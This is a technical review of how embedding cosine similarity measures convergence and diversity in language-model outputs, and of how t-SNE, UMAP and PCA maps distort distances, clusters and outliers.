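Answers from successive turns of a conversation are not independent samples, because the model can see its earlier answers when it generates each new one. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asked models for a substantively different answer within one conversation, and another language model rated the diversity of the answers from 1 to 5. On one set of open-ended prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.77 with independent samples and 4.30 with successive turns, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 1.47 to 1.81. Similarity between turns thus depends partly on how well a model uses the conversation so far.

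Researchers can apply the between-model formula to two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A high value means the answers changed little from one checkpoint to the other. To find out whether training made the model more repetitive, researchers need to compare the within-model similarity at each checkpoint.

### Measuring a change over time

Cosine convergence is a positive change in one of these averages:

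change in similarity = S(t₂) − S(t₁)

Here S is the chosen average, and t₁ and t₂ are two dates, checkpoints or stages of a conversation. For a conversation, S might be the average similarity between successive turns, computed over the first ten turns and again over the last ten. The prompts, encoder and sampling settings should stay the same.

Between-model similarity can rise even if the models' typical answers get no closer. For embeddings of length 1, it equals the dot product of the two models' mean embeddings, a and b:

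between-model similarity = a · b = ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

A model's mean embedding gets longer as its answers become more repetitive. Suppose two models' means each have a length of 0.80, and the cosine between them is 0.90. Between-model similarity is then 0.58. If each model becomes more repetitive while its typical answer stays the same, and both lengths rise to 0.95, between-model similarity rises to 0.81 even though the cosine between the means is still 0.90. In one of their measures, Schaeffer and colleagues remove the effect of length by scaling each model's mean to length 1 before comparing the means.

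### What raises similarity without agreement

The prompt has the largest known effect on similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, and of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. A change in what users ask can therefore look like convergence in a model's logs. If the share of pairs that answer the same question rose from 10% to 30%, the average cosine would rise from about 0.17 to 0.29, even if the model had not changed.

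Boilerplate refusals have a similar effect. Suppose refusals have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.30 with other answers, and the other answers average 0.50 among themselves. If the share of refusals grows from 20% to 60%, the overall average rises from 0.45 to 0.57. The models do agree more often on refusing, but their other answers are as varied as before. Reporting the refusal rate and scoring the remaining answers separately would show both facts.

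Length and format can also affect similarity scores. Longer texts can have higher cosines with some encoders, as Liu and Shu found with Reddit comments. Language-model essays were far more alike than human ones when measured with a style encoder, but a semantic encoder showed no difference. Format can also vary by model. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers were lists of several metaphors, and all 132 came from five of the models.

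A shared writing style alone seems to have little effect on cosine similarity, at least with the encoder in that study. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Style could still matter more among answers on the same topic.

### Nearly the same words, opposite advice

Suppose a user asks about cleaning a bathroom with bleach and ammonia, and two models answer as follows:

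- "Never mix bleach with ammonia. Open a window, wear gloves and rinse the sink well before you start."
- "Always mix bleach with ammonia. Open a window, wear gloves and rinse the sink well before you start."

The answer that begins with "Always" is dangerous, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. The two answers each have 18 different words and share 17 of them. A crude encoder that assigns one coordinate to each word and counts occurrences gives them a cosine of 17/18, or 0.94. A third answer, "Combining those two cleaners releases toxic gas, so keep them apart", agrees with the safe answer but shares no words with it, so their cosine is 0.

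A modern encoder would probably place the third answer much closer to the safe one, but it could still place the two opposite answers very close together. In Frias's audit, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a cosine of 0.96. If five models gave one of the opposite bleach answers and five gave the other, and those two answers also had a cosine of 0.96, the average over all 45 pairs would be 0.98. That average would suggest near-total agreement, even though the models were evenly split on whether to produce a toxic gas. Safe and unsafe answers to one prompt were also hard to separate by their similarity to a safe prototype.

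For advice like this, a researcher should have a person or a tested classifier label what each answer recommends, then report the share of answers that make each recommendation.

### Homogeneity across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of convergence between models, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extracted about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. The main paper covers 25 of these models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. They embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

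In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but Jiang and colleagues report that 81% of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only between 0.1 and 0.2.

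They also found matches that don't depend on an encoder. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. These examples do not show how common such overlap is.

On their own, the cosine results show only that answers to one query are much closer to each other than to answers to unrelated queries. Any writers who stayed on topic would produce the same pattern, so the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline".

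Schaeffer and colleagues built a more demanding comparison from the original answers of 43 of the models. They looked for pairs of answers to the same query that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To identify the ideas, they had a language model label the main idea of each answer for 15 queries, and they clustered the answers' embeddings for 50 queries. The clustering is partly circular because the cosines come from the same embeddings.

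| Pairs with different ideas | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas labeled by a language model | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Ideas separated by clustering | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |

The 61.2% reported for min-p is about two to three times the shares above 0.8 in this table, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some convergence remains after accounting for the shared prompt. The comparison is rough because the original heatmap for min-p appears to count queries by the average similarity of one model's answers, while the table counts individual pairs from many models.

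No single cosine threshold would work for all queries, because the typical cosine between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 labeled queries. Within a query, cosine only modestly predicted whether two answers shared an idea, with a median AUC of 0.727.

As with remote-clique, an average near 0.8 doesn't show how the answers are distributed. Suppose two answers have a cosine of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. If 80% of answers share one idea and each of the rest has a different idea, the average is 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70, or about 0.80. The average would be the same if every answer expressed the same idea in looser paraphrases and every pair had a cosine of 0.80.

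Labels that don't depend on embeddings give more direct evidence. A language model labeled what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's models and in 80.5% of 750 answers from the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the models did concentrate on one idea. But time was an unusually favorable example. In a separate labeling, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time but only 23% about nature.

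Cosine similarity partly tracked these differences between topics. Across the 12 topics, the rank correlation between within-model similarity and the share of the most common idea was 0.61. This estimate is imprecise with so few topics, but it suggests that average cosine is more useful for comparing topics than for deciding whether a particular pair shares an idea.

*Artificial Hivemind* also tests whether models are distinguishable. For each query, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted the models that produced them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model occupied its own region of the embedding space, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Neither paper establishes what count to expect from 25 varied writers.

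The biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline, so the cosine results cannot show that models are less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and models that do the same might be reproducing a common human choice. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Small changes to a prompt can also move the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the average distance across all models' answers rose from 0.341 to 0.443. Length probably doesn't explain the increase, since the answers became about 26% shorter. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to 34%, but the effective number of ideas did not change significantly, rising only from 3.34 to 3.99. A company could therefore make a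 model's outputs look more or less alike by rewriting its system prompt, without retraining the model.

### When variation is wanted

Whether similar answers are a problem depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) proposes defining a meaningful difference separately for eight kinds of task. A change of plot or genre matters when a user asks for a story, but if the user asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, two different answers mean that at least one is wrong. A general diversity score would reward the variation in both cases.

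To test the framework, 22 people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half used the framework's definitions, and half had only a general instruction to look for meaningful differences. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90. Jain and colleagues then compared automatic scores with the second group's labels. The last column gives the range for three language-model judges given each task's definition.

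| Task | Meaningful difference | Embedding distance | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | None expected | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Question with several correct answers | Another correct answer | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | Another option | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Open-ended problem or design | Another strategy | 0.66 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Encyclopedia question | Another factual perspective | 0.79 | 0.76–0.87 |
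| Creative writing | Other creative elements | 0.79 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Advice or opinion | Another view | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| All 105 pairs | | 0.78 | 0.90–0.94 |

The eighth kind of task, mathematical problems with one correct answer but several methods of solution, was not part of this test.

The 0.43 for questions with one correct answer probably reflects a perfect ranking, despite being low. Each task had only 15 pairs, each labeled either "same" or "different". A score with 15 distinct values can't reach a rank correlation of 1 with such labels, even if it ranks every "different" pair above every "same" pair. The highest possible correlation is 0.87 when the labels are almost evenly split, and only 0.43 when a single pair has the minority label. The other three general-purpose scores for this task also match values that are possible with a 14-to-1 split. Likewise, 0.82 and 0.59 are the highest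 possible values for splits of 10 to 5 and 13 to 2.

Embedding distance may therefore have done better in this test than the table suggests, and in creative writing its correlation was higher than those of two of the three judges. The stronger argument for the framework is that the same distance can be desirable in a story but a sign of error in a factual answer, a problem that remains however high the correlation is.

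Jain and colleagues found that sampling methods that ignore the task can produce variation where it is unwanted. They tested five models on 344 prompts, with five answers per prompt. General requests for diverse answers, and higher sampling temperatures, produced about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer. When the instructions specified what should vary for each task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer to those questions. On mathematical problems, the specific instructions produced about two or three solution strategies. The judges counted differences using the same definitions as the instructions, so these results partly show that the models followed instructions.

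The choice of measure also matters when comparing checkpoints. Earlier work found that models' word choices become more predictable during alignment training, but in preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that the number of meaningfully different answers did not necessarily fall as this happened.

### Human ratings of short stories

In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), training methods ranked differently by cosine distance than by human ratings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with their own method, DivLM, and two earlier ones, DDPO and DQO. For each of 30 prompts, three people rated sets of five stories from each model. The automatic scores came from ten stories for each of 100 prompts.

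| Method | Human diversity, 1–5 | Diversity reward | Cosine distance | Human quality, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.45 | 4.02 |
| DDPO | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.27 | 4.01 |

The cosine distances in the table are twice the published values, because Solati Dehkordi and Lampos halve the usual distance. Their diversity reward is a hand-built average of four scores that measure how evenly the stories cover genres, styles and tones, and how rarely names recur. A language model identifies these features. DivLM is trained with this reward, so its high reward score is expected, but the human ratings are a separate check.

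The reward ranked the three methods in the same order as human readers did, while cosine distance put DDPO slightly ahead of DivLM. This is weak evidence that the reward is generally better, since a random ordering of three methods would match the human ranking a sixth of the time. DDPO's stories were also poor, and fewer than 2% were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers may have given these stories lower diversity ratings because they were bad, in which case the stories could still have differed from one another, as cosine distance indicated.

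A further experiment provides better evidence that cosine distance misses variation in tone and style. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced the diversity reward with cosine distance during training, the final distance was 0.46, almost the same as DivLM's 0.45. But the average diversity reward was only 0.486, compared with DivLM's 0.705, so the stories covered a much narrower range of tones and styles.

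The study also has the kind of human reference that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. People's stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.59, compared with 0.25 for the original Llama model's stories. Different members of an online writing community wrote the human stories, so part of the gap may reflect individual style.

Comparing training stages shows why any measure of convergence should be reported with a measure of quality. After extra training on fiction, Llama's average distance rose from 0.25 to 0.35, but the share of complete stories fell from 73% to 11%. Reinforcement learning then raised the distance to 0.45 and the share of complete stories to 98.5%. A researcher who saw only the distances would conclude that both stages had simply made the stories more varied.

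### Embeddings, judges and shared phrases

Chen and colleagues compared automatic scores on a much larger scale. They scored 58,090 answers in 5,809 sets of about ten. The answers came from 60 conditions, which combined three models, four collections of prompts and five sampling methods. They embedded the answers with BGE-M3 and measured diversity as the mean pairwise cosine distance within a set. They measured novelty as an answer's distance from the nearest of ten ordinary answers that the same model had given to the same prompt.

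A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the same texts for diversity and novelty. An n-gram score measured the share of each answer that fell outside any run of 5 to 12 words also found in the comparison answers. The table gives the rank correlations between the three kinds of score.

| Scores compared | Novelty, across conditions | Novelty, within prompts | Diversity, across conditions | Diversity, within prompts |
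|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Judge and n-gram | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Embedding and n-gram | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Embedding distance is a good substitute for the judge when comparing the average novelty of whole methods, but a poor one for picking the most novel of ten answers. The two within-prompt columns compare ten answers from one method for novelty, but sets from five methods for diversity. The ten answers may differ little, so it is unsurprising that agreement falls less for diversity.

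Chen and colleagues argue that measurement noise doesn't explain the disagreement. They randomly split the prompts in half, and each score's averages for the 60 conditions correlated at 0.969 or higher between the halves. This is convincing evidence that the averages are stable, but it doesn't show that the judge's rating of a single answer is, so noise could still contribute to the 0.38.

Changing the encoder made little difference for novelty but more for diversity. Across conditions, the three encoders' correlations with the judge ranged from 0.90 to 0.92 for novelty and from 0.52 to 0.67 for diversity. The n-gram scores approached their maximum once the judge's rating reached 2 or 3, while embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. Embedding distance is therefore better than n-gram scores at distinguishing moderately varied answers from very varied ones.

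The judge is itself an uncertain standard for diversity. Chen and colleagues had five language models rate the same outputs and measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.654 for novelty, 0.586 for quality and 0.392 for diversity. All five judges gave the same diversity rating to 5.3% of the sets, and their ratings were within one point for 38.9%.

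The diversity figure comes from only 95 sets, all from one model using one method. Agreement might be higher across methods, where the differences are larger. However, Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the main comparison, agreed least with the other judges on diversity and rated it 0.62 to 1.16 points higher on average. The correlation of 0.67 between embeddings and the judge could therefore be low because of the embeddings, the judge or both. The study has no human ratings to help determine which.

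## Reducing embeddings to a two-dimensional map

People cannot look at a 384-dimensional embedding space, so researchers often reduce embeddings to two dimensions and plot them. The resulting map usually shows which texts belong together, but it is a poor guide to how far apart the groups are, how varied each group is, or how distinct the groups are. A map can therefore suggest hypotheses about a dataset, but testing them requires the original embeddings.

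### How PCA draws a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean embedding and finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most. It then finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. A text's positions along these two directions are its map coordinates, and the map omits variation in all other directions.

PCA projection can shorten the distance between two prompts but never lengthen it, so prompts that are close on the map may be far apart in the original space. PCA software reports the share of the total variance that the map keeps, which shows how much is missing.

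A two-dimensional PCA map keeps only a small share of the variance when the data contains many unrelated groups. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) plots ten groups of 100 points whose centres are all equally far apart. The differences between the centres are spread evenly over nine directions, so a PCA map keeps only about 22% of the variance and the groups overlap. A t-SNE map of the same points separates them. A dataset covering ten unrelated harms could behave the same way.

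### How t-SNE draws a map

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) tries to keep neighbours together and makes no attempt to preserve distances in general. It first converts each point's distances to the other points into affinities that add up to 1. The affinity of point i for point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points in the original space and the sum covers all points other than i. The width σᵢ is different for each point. The algorithm adjusts it until the point has a chosen effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which is often about 30. It then averages the two affinities for each pair and rescales them so that they add up to 1 over the whole dataset.

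Affinities on the map follow a different formula. For two points at map distance mᵢⱼ, the affinity qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + mᵢⱼ²). The algorithm starts from an initial arrangement and moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

mismatch = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

These steps largely discard the three features that people most naturally read from a map. One is the distance between clusters. The exponential in the first formula is about 0.000004 at a distance of 5σ and even smaller at 10σ. Both values are effectively zero, so the algorithm has almost no information about which of two distant clusters is further away.

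The map loses each cluster's spread because σᵢ adapts to each point's surroundings. Suppose one group contains near-copies about 0.1 apart and another contains varied prompts about 0.8 apart, arranged in the same pattern. σ is eight times as large in the second group, so both groups have the same affinities and can occupy equal areas on the map.

The width of a gap is unreliable because the mismatch penalizes errors unequally. If a pair has p = 0.01 but q = 0.001, the map has separated two neighbours, and the pair's term adds 0.023 to the total. If a pair has p = 0.001 but q = 0.01, the map has placed the two points too close together, yet the pair's term is −0.002. The second error raises the total only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others.

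The settings also affect the picture. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a tutorial for biologists, warns that the number of visible clusters can change strongly with the perplexity. Another setting, early exaggeration, strengthens the attraction between points at the start. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), lower values give more separate clusters, while higher values emphasize the connections between them.

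### How UMAP draws a map

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) first links each point to its nearest neighbours, often 15 of them. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight

w = exp(−(d − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to point i's nearest neighbour and σᵢ is again a local scale. UMAP then arranges the points on the map so that a similar network of links would result, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

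Subtracting ρᵢ removes much of the information about density. Fifteen neighbours at distances from 0.10 to 0.20 get the same weights as fifteen spaced in the same way from 0.80 to 0.90. A point outside the list of neighbours normally gets no link, whether it narrowly missed the list or is on an unrelated subject. Another setting controls how tightly points can pack on the map, so the apparent density of a cluster depends partly on the value the researcher chooses.

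### Why no flat map can keep every distance

A better algorithm could not fix all of this, because at most three points on a flat surface can be equally far from each other, whereas many unrelated texts can be nearly equidistant in an embedding space. If 1,000 texts are all equally far apart, any flat map that keeps them separate must place the furthest pair at least 30 times as far apart as the closest pair, because that many points cannot keep a minimum distance from each other without spreading out.

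*The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) measured this effect on gene-activity data from individual cells. Within groups of nearly equidistant cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200 after reduction to two dimensions. In the two-dimensional maps, groups of closely spaced cells looked much like groups of widely spaced cells.

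Li and Mossel prove a related limit that applies to any method. If many points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on any two-dimensional map is very close to at least one point that was originally far from it. Two prompts that are neighbours on a map may therefore have little in common.

### What a t-SNE map cannot reveal about clusters

Earlier work proved that t-SNE separates sufficiently distinct clusters. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that the strength of clusters in the original data cannot be inferred from the t-SNE map.

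They measure strength mainly by the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and values near 0 mean the clusters barely differ.

The theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points. For any ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1, there is another dataset whose average silhouette score is ε times the original's, but t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both datasets at every perplexity. An output here means an arrangement of points that the algorithm would leave unchanged. A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

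To construct such an impostor, Bergam and colleagues add the same constant C to every squared distance. The formula for affinities then contains

exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−d²/2σ²) × exp(−C/2σ²)

The last factor appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Multiplying all distances by the same number also has no effect, because σ changes to match. So shrinking the distances and then adding a constant can make all the points almost equidistant without changing the map.

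The same thing can happen with text embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. In the invented datasets below, cosine similarity has one value for all pairs within a cluster and another for all pairs from different clusters.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity within clusters | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity between clusters | 0.50 | 0.02 |
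| Squared distance within clusters | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Silhouette score | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Each squared distance in dataset B is one-fifth of the corresponding value in A, plus 1.76. The two datasets therefore have the same t-SNE maps, even though the texts within each cluster of B are nearly unrelated to each other.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for gene-activity data from 2,638 cells. The impostor's clusters were much weaker than the original's, but the two maps were almost indistinguishable. The impostor kept the order of the distances between cells, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours as in the original data. The groups in the impostor's map were therefore real, but the map made weak groups look as distinct as strong ones.

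The construction can require almost as many dimensions as there are points. A 384-dimensional encoder may therefore be unable to produce an exact impostor of a dataset with 10,000 prompts, so the theorem does not prove that any particular safety map is badly exaggerated. The effect can still occur with fewer dimensions. When Bergam and colleagues reduced simulated data with PCA before mapping it, as many researchers do, the maps were no longer identical, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

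Nearly identical data can also give very different maps. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two t-SNE outputs with the same number of points can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In their demonstration, changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% produced strikingly different maps.

A single added point can have a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the overall mean, the separation disappeared. In so many dimensions, the central point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, which makes it an extreme hub. Removing or down-weighting hubs before drawing a map may therefore be worthwhile.

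They found the same weakness in text embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points designed to link different topics could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the map. They chose those points to cause damage, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary texts have this effect.

### What happens to outliers

They also prove a limit on how far t-SNE can separate a single outlier from the other points. They measure separation as the gap between the outlier and the rest, divided by the width of the rest, or by 1 if that width is smaller than 1. On a large dataset, no t-SNE output can have a separation above about 3.27, however extreme the outlier was in the original data. In practice, they seldom saw values above 0.2.

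t-SNE can hide outliers because every point's affinities add up to 1. Even the most remote point counts as a neighbour of some other point, so the algorithm pulls it towards the rest. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. A researcher looking for unusual jailbreaks should therefore rank prompts by their distance to their nearest neighbours in the original embedding space.

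Bergam and colleagues point out that t-SNE may help to filter out noise because it ignores a constant added to all squared distances. In one experiment, they sampled two clusters in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became nearly equal as the number of dimensions grew, but t-SNE still separated the clusters correctly.

### The best t-SNE map can be a single point

Li and Mossel study the arrangement with the lowest possible mismatch. If more than three original points are all the same distance apart, the best two-dimensional arrangement puts them all in the same place. They also prove that when all the widths σᵢ are equal, the best map of a large random sample from a high-dimensional sphere puts nearly all the points in a tiny ball.

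People do not normally see such maps, because the software stops at a local minimum, an arrangement that small movements cannot improve. This could reconcile the result with the earlier proofs that t-SNE can find clusters. Another possible explanation is that the clusters are visible after zooming in on the ball, even though many neighbours within each cluster are wrong. Li and Mossel's numerical examples mainly support the second explanation, but both could be true. If the first is right, some of t-SNE's success depends on where the algorithm starts and stops, and running it longer would not necessarily improve the map.

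### Experiments with UMAP

The theorems about t-SNE's affinities do not apply to UMAP, which uses different weights. Bergam and colleagues ran some of the same tests on UMAP and found partly similar behaviour. UMAP produced similar-looking clusters for the cell data and the impostor, although the clusters' positions changed. It was also unstable on nearly equidistant points and tended to place outliers deep inside clusters. A single central point disrupted UMAP less than it disrupted t-SNE.

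Chari and Pachter provide more extensive evidence, again from gene activity. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction. They measured the difference with Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for UMAP and t-SNE. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. They also ranked cell types by distance from a given type, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ones.

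Their most relevant result for comparing safety datasets concerns cells from two sources, which researchers had merged with two different methods. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on UMAP maps one seemed to mix them thoroughly and the other seemed to leave them apart. A map of prompts coloured by benchmark could similarly show separate regions for benchmarks that overlap considerably.

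New prompts added to a map of old ones may appear to fall into the old categories even if they don't belong there. Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to one dataset and then used it to place uniformly random points, which took on a structure like that of the original data.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and over 40% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. Drawing on earlier benchmarks and user studies, Jeon and colleagues conclude that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, the density of clusters or the separation of known classes. For those comparisons they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve distances directly.

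Jeon and colleagues disagree with Bergam and colleagues about outliers, perhaps partly because they judge success differently. Jeon and colleagues rely mainly on a study in which people used maps to pick out outliers, while Bergam and colleagues' theorem is about how far away an outlier appears. But the fraud example shows that t-SNE can also hide outliers altogether, so a map without visible outliers is not evidence that a dataset has none.

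### What the maps do well

Chari and Pachter argued that t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary. They built a method that forces data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant, and showed that the elephant preserved distances as well as t-SNE and UMAP or better by two measures. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result but defended t-SNE and UMAP, objecting that both measures ignore whether a map keeps similar cells together.

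They added measures that account for this. On t-SNE and UMAP maps of three datasets, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of the same cell type, compared with less than 62% on PCA and elephant maps. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept only 15% to 40% of a cell's original nearest neighbours, and the other two kept less than 5%. A cell's neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were therefore usually of the right type, but often were not its original neighbours.

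The cell types in those datasets came from earlier clustering, which could have biased the comparison towards maps that emphasize clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated data with known classes, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP can show real groups.

They also found that silhouette scores were much higher on the maps than in the original space. They suggest that distances in high dimensions can obscure clusters, and that preserving those distances in a map may be undesirable. Work by Bergam and colleagues suggests another explanation, that the maps exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Both explanations could apply to the same map, which might show the right groups but put far too much space between them.

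Lause and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then checking them in the original space. They agree with Chari and Pachter that researchers should not base further quantitative analysis on two-dimensional coordinates. For a safety dataset, a researcher could sensibly use a map to spot an unexpected isolated group of prompts, then read twenty of them and perhaps find that they are all in the wrong language.

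### Double-dipping

Double-dipping means using the same data to choose a hypothesis or method and to test it. With maps, it often happens when a researcher tries several settings, keeps the map with the clearest clusters, and cites their clarity as evidence that the clusters exist.

A clustering algorithm divides data into clusters even when the data have no natural groups. The common algorithm k-means divides points into k groups so that each point is closest to the centre of its own group. If points fill a square evenly and k-means cuts it into quarters, the average silhouette score is about 0.41. For points spread evenly along a line that k-means cuts in half, it is about 0.63. Neither shape contains a gap, so a clearly positive silhouette score is not enough to show that clusters exist.

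Choosing the best of many maps raises the silhouette score further. It also favours settings that exaggerate gaps, because the score is calculated from the map itself. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) makes the same point with maps of fibre tracts. The score can be used to compare how tidy the clusters are in different maps, but not to tell whether a difference is real or an artifact.

Double-dipping can be less deliberate. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that researchers often use a map to confirm that their data and method look right, then explore the same map for new patterns. For example, a researcher who accepts a map because it separates fraud from self-harm should not then cite that separation as a finding.

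The problem is less serious when the labels come from outside the map. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, altered language models to give harmful answers to people in distress. They embedded 6,048 answers from altered and unaltered models, reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP and calculated a silhouette score. They then compared this score with those obtained after shuffling the labels (a permutation test).

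Such a test can show that position on the map is related to the label, because UMAP did not use the labels. It does not make the size of the silhouette score meaningful in the original space. The answers came from several turns of the same conversations, so they were not independent. Shuffling labels within each conversation would be safer than shuffling them all together.

### Entropy on a UMAP grid

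Cox and colleagues introduced grid entropy, a diversity score calculated from a map. They reduce the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, lay a grid over the map and count the texts in each cell. The score uses the same formula as the entropy of harm categories, with cells in place of categories. Unlike remote-clique, it can show when most of the texts sit in a few places.

However, UMAP can spread near-copies over a large area. Suppose a dataset has 500 varied prompts, spread evenly over 50 cells, and 500 near-copies of a single prompt. If the near-copies all landed in one other cell, the entropy would be 2.65, equivalent to about 14 equally full cells. If UMAP spread the same near-copies evenly over another 50 cells, the entropy would be 4.61, equivalent to 100 equally full cells.

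Grid entropy also depends on the size of the cells and on the random seed, the number that determines the algorithm's random choices. Two datasets are comparable only if they share the same map and grid, and measuring how much the score varies takes several runs. As a precaution, Cox and colleagues chose UMAP settings that made map distances correlate with distances between the original 512-dimensional embeddings, and they checked their conclusions with other embedding metrics.

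A researcher can avoid the map by using partition entropy, a similar measure that Su and colleagues describe. It groups the embeddings with k-means and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. The result still depends on the encoder and the number of groups, but not on how UMAP arranges the embeddings.

### A divergence below zero

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses UMAP to judge whether a new set of programming problems is novel. It defines novelty as how much the distribution of the new problems differs from that of an existing benchmark, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The true divergence is never negative, but the paper's estimate of it can be.

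Suppose there are m new problems and n existing ones, reduced to d dimensions. For new problem i, let νᵢ be the distance to its kth nearest existing problem and ρᵢ the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the other new problems. The estimate is

novelty = (d/m) Σ ln(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + ln(n/(m − 1))

The first term is large when new problems are far from existing ones but close to each other. The second term corrects for the different sizes of the two sets.

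The estimate turned negative when Garg and colleagues compared a subset of problems from the website LeetCode with the full collection. Suppose the subset has 160 problems, the collection has 3,511 and d is 10. If every νᵢ is half of ρᵢ, the first term is 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.93. The correction is ln(3,511/159), or 3.10, so the estimate is −3.84.

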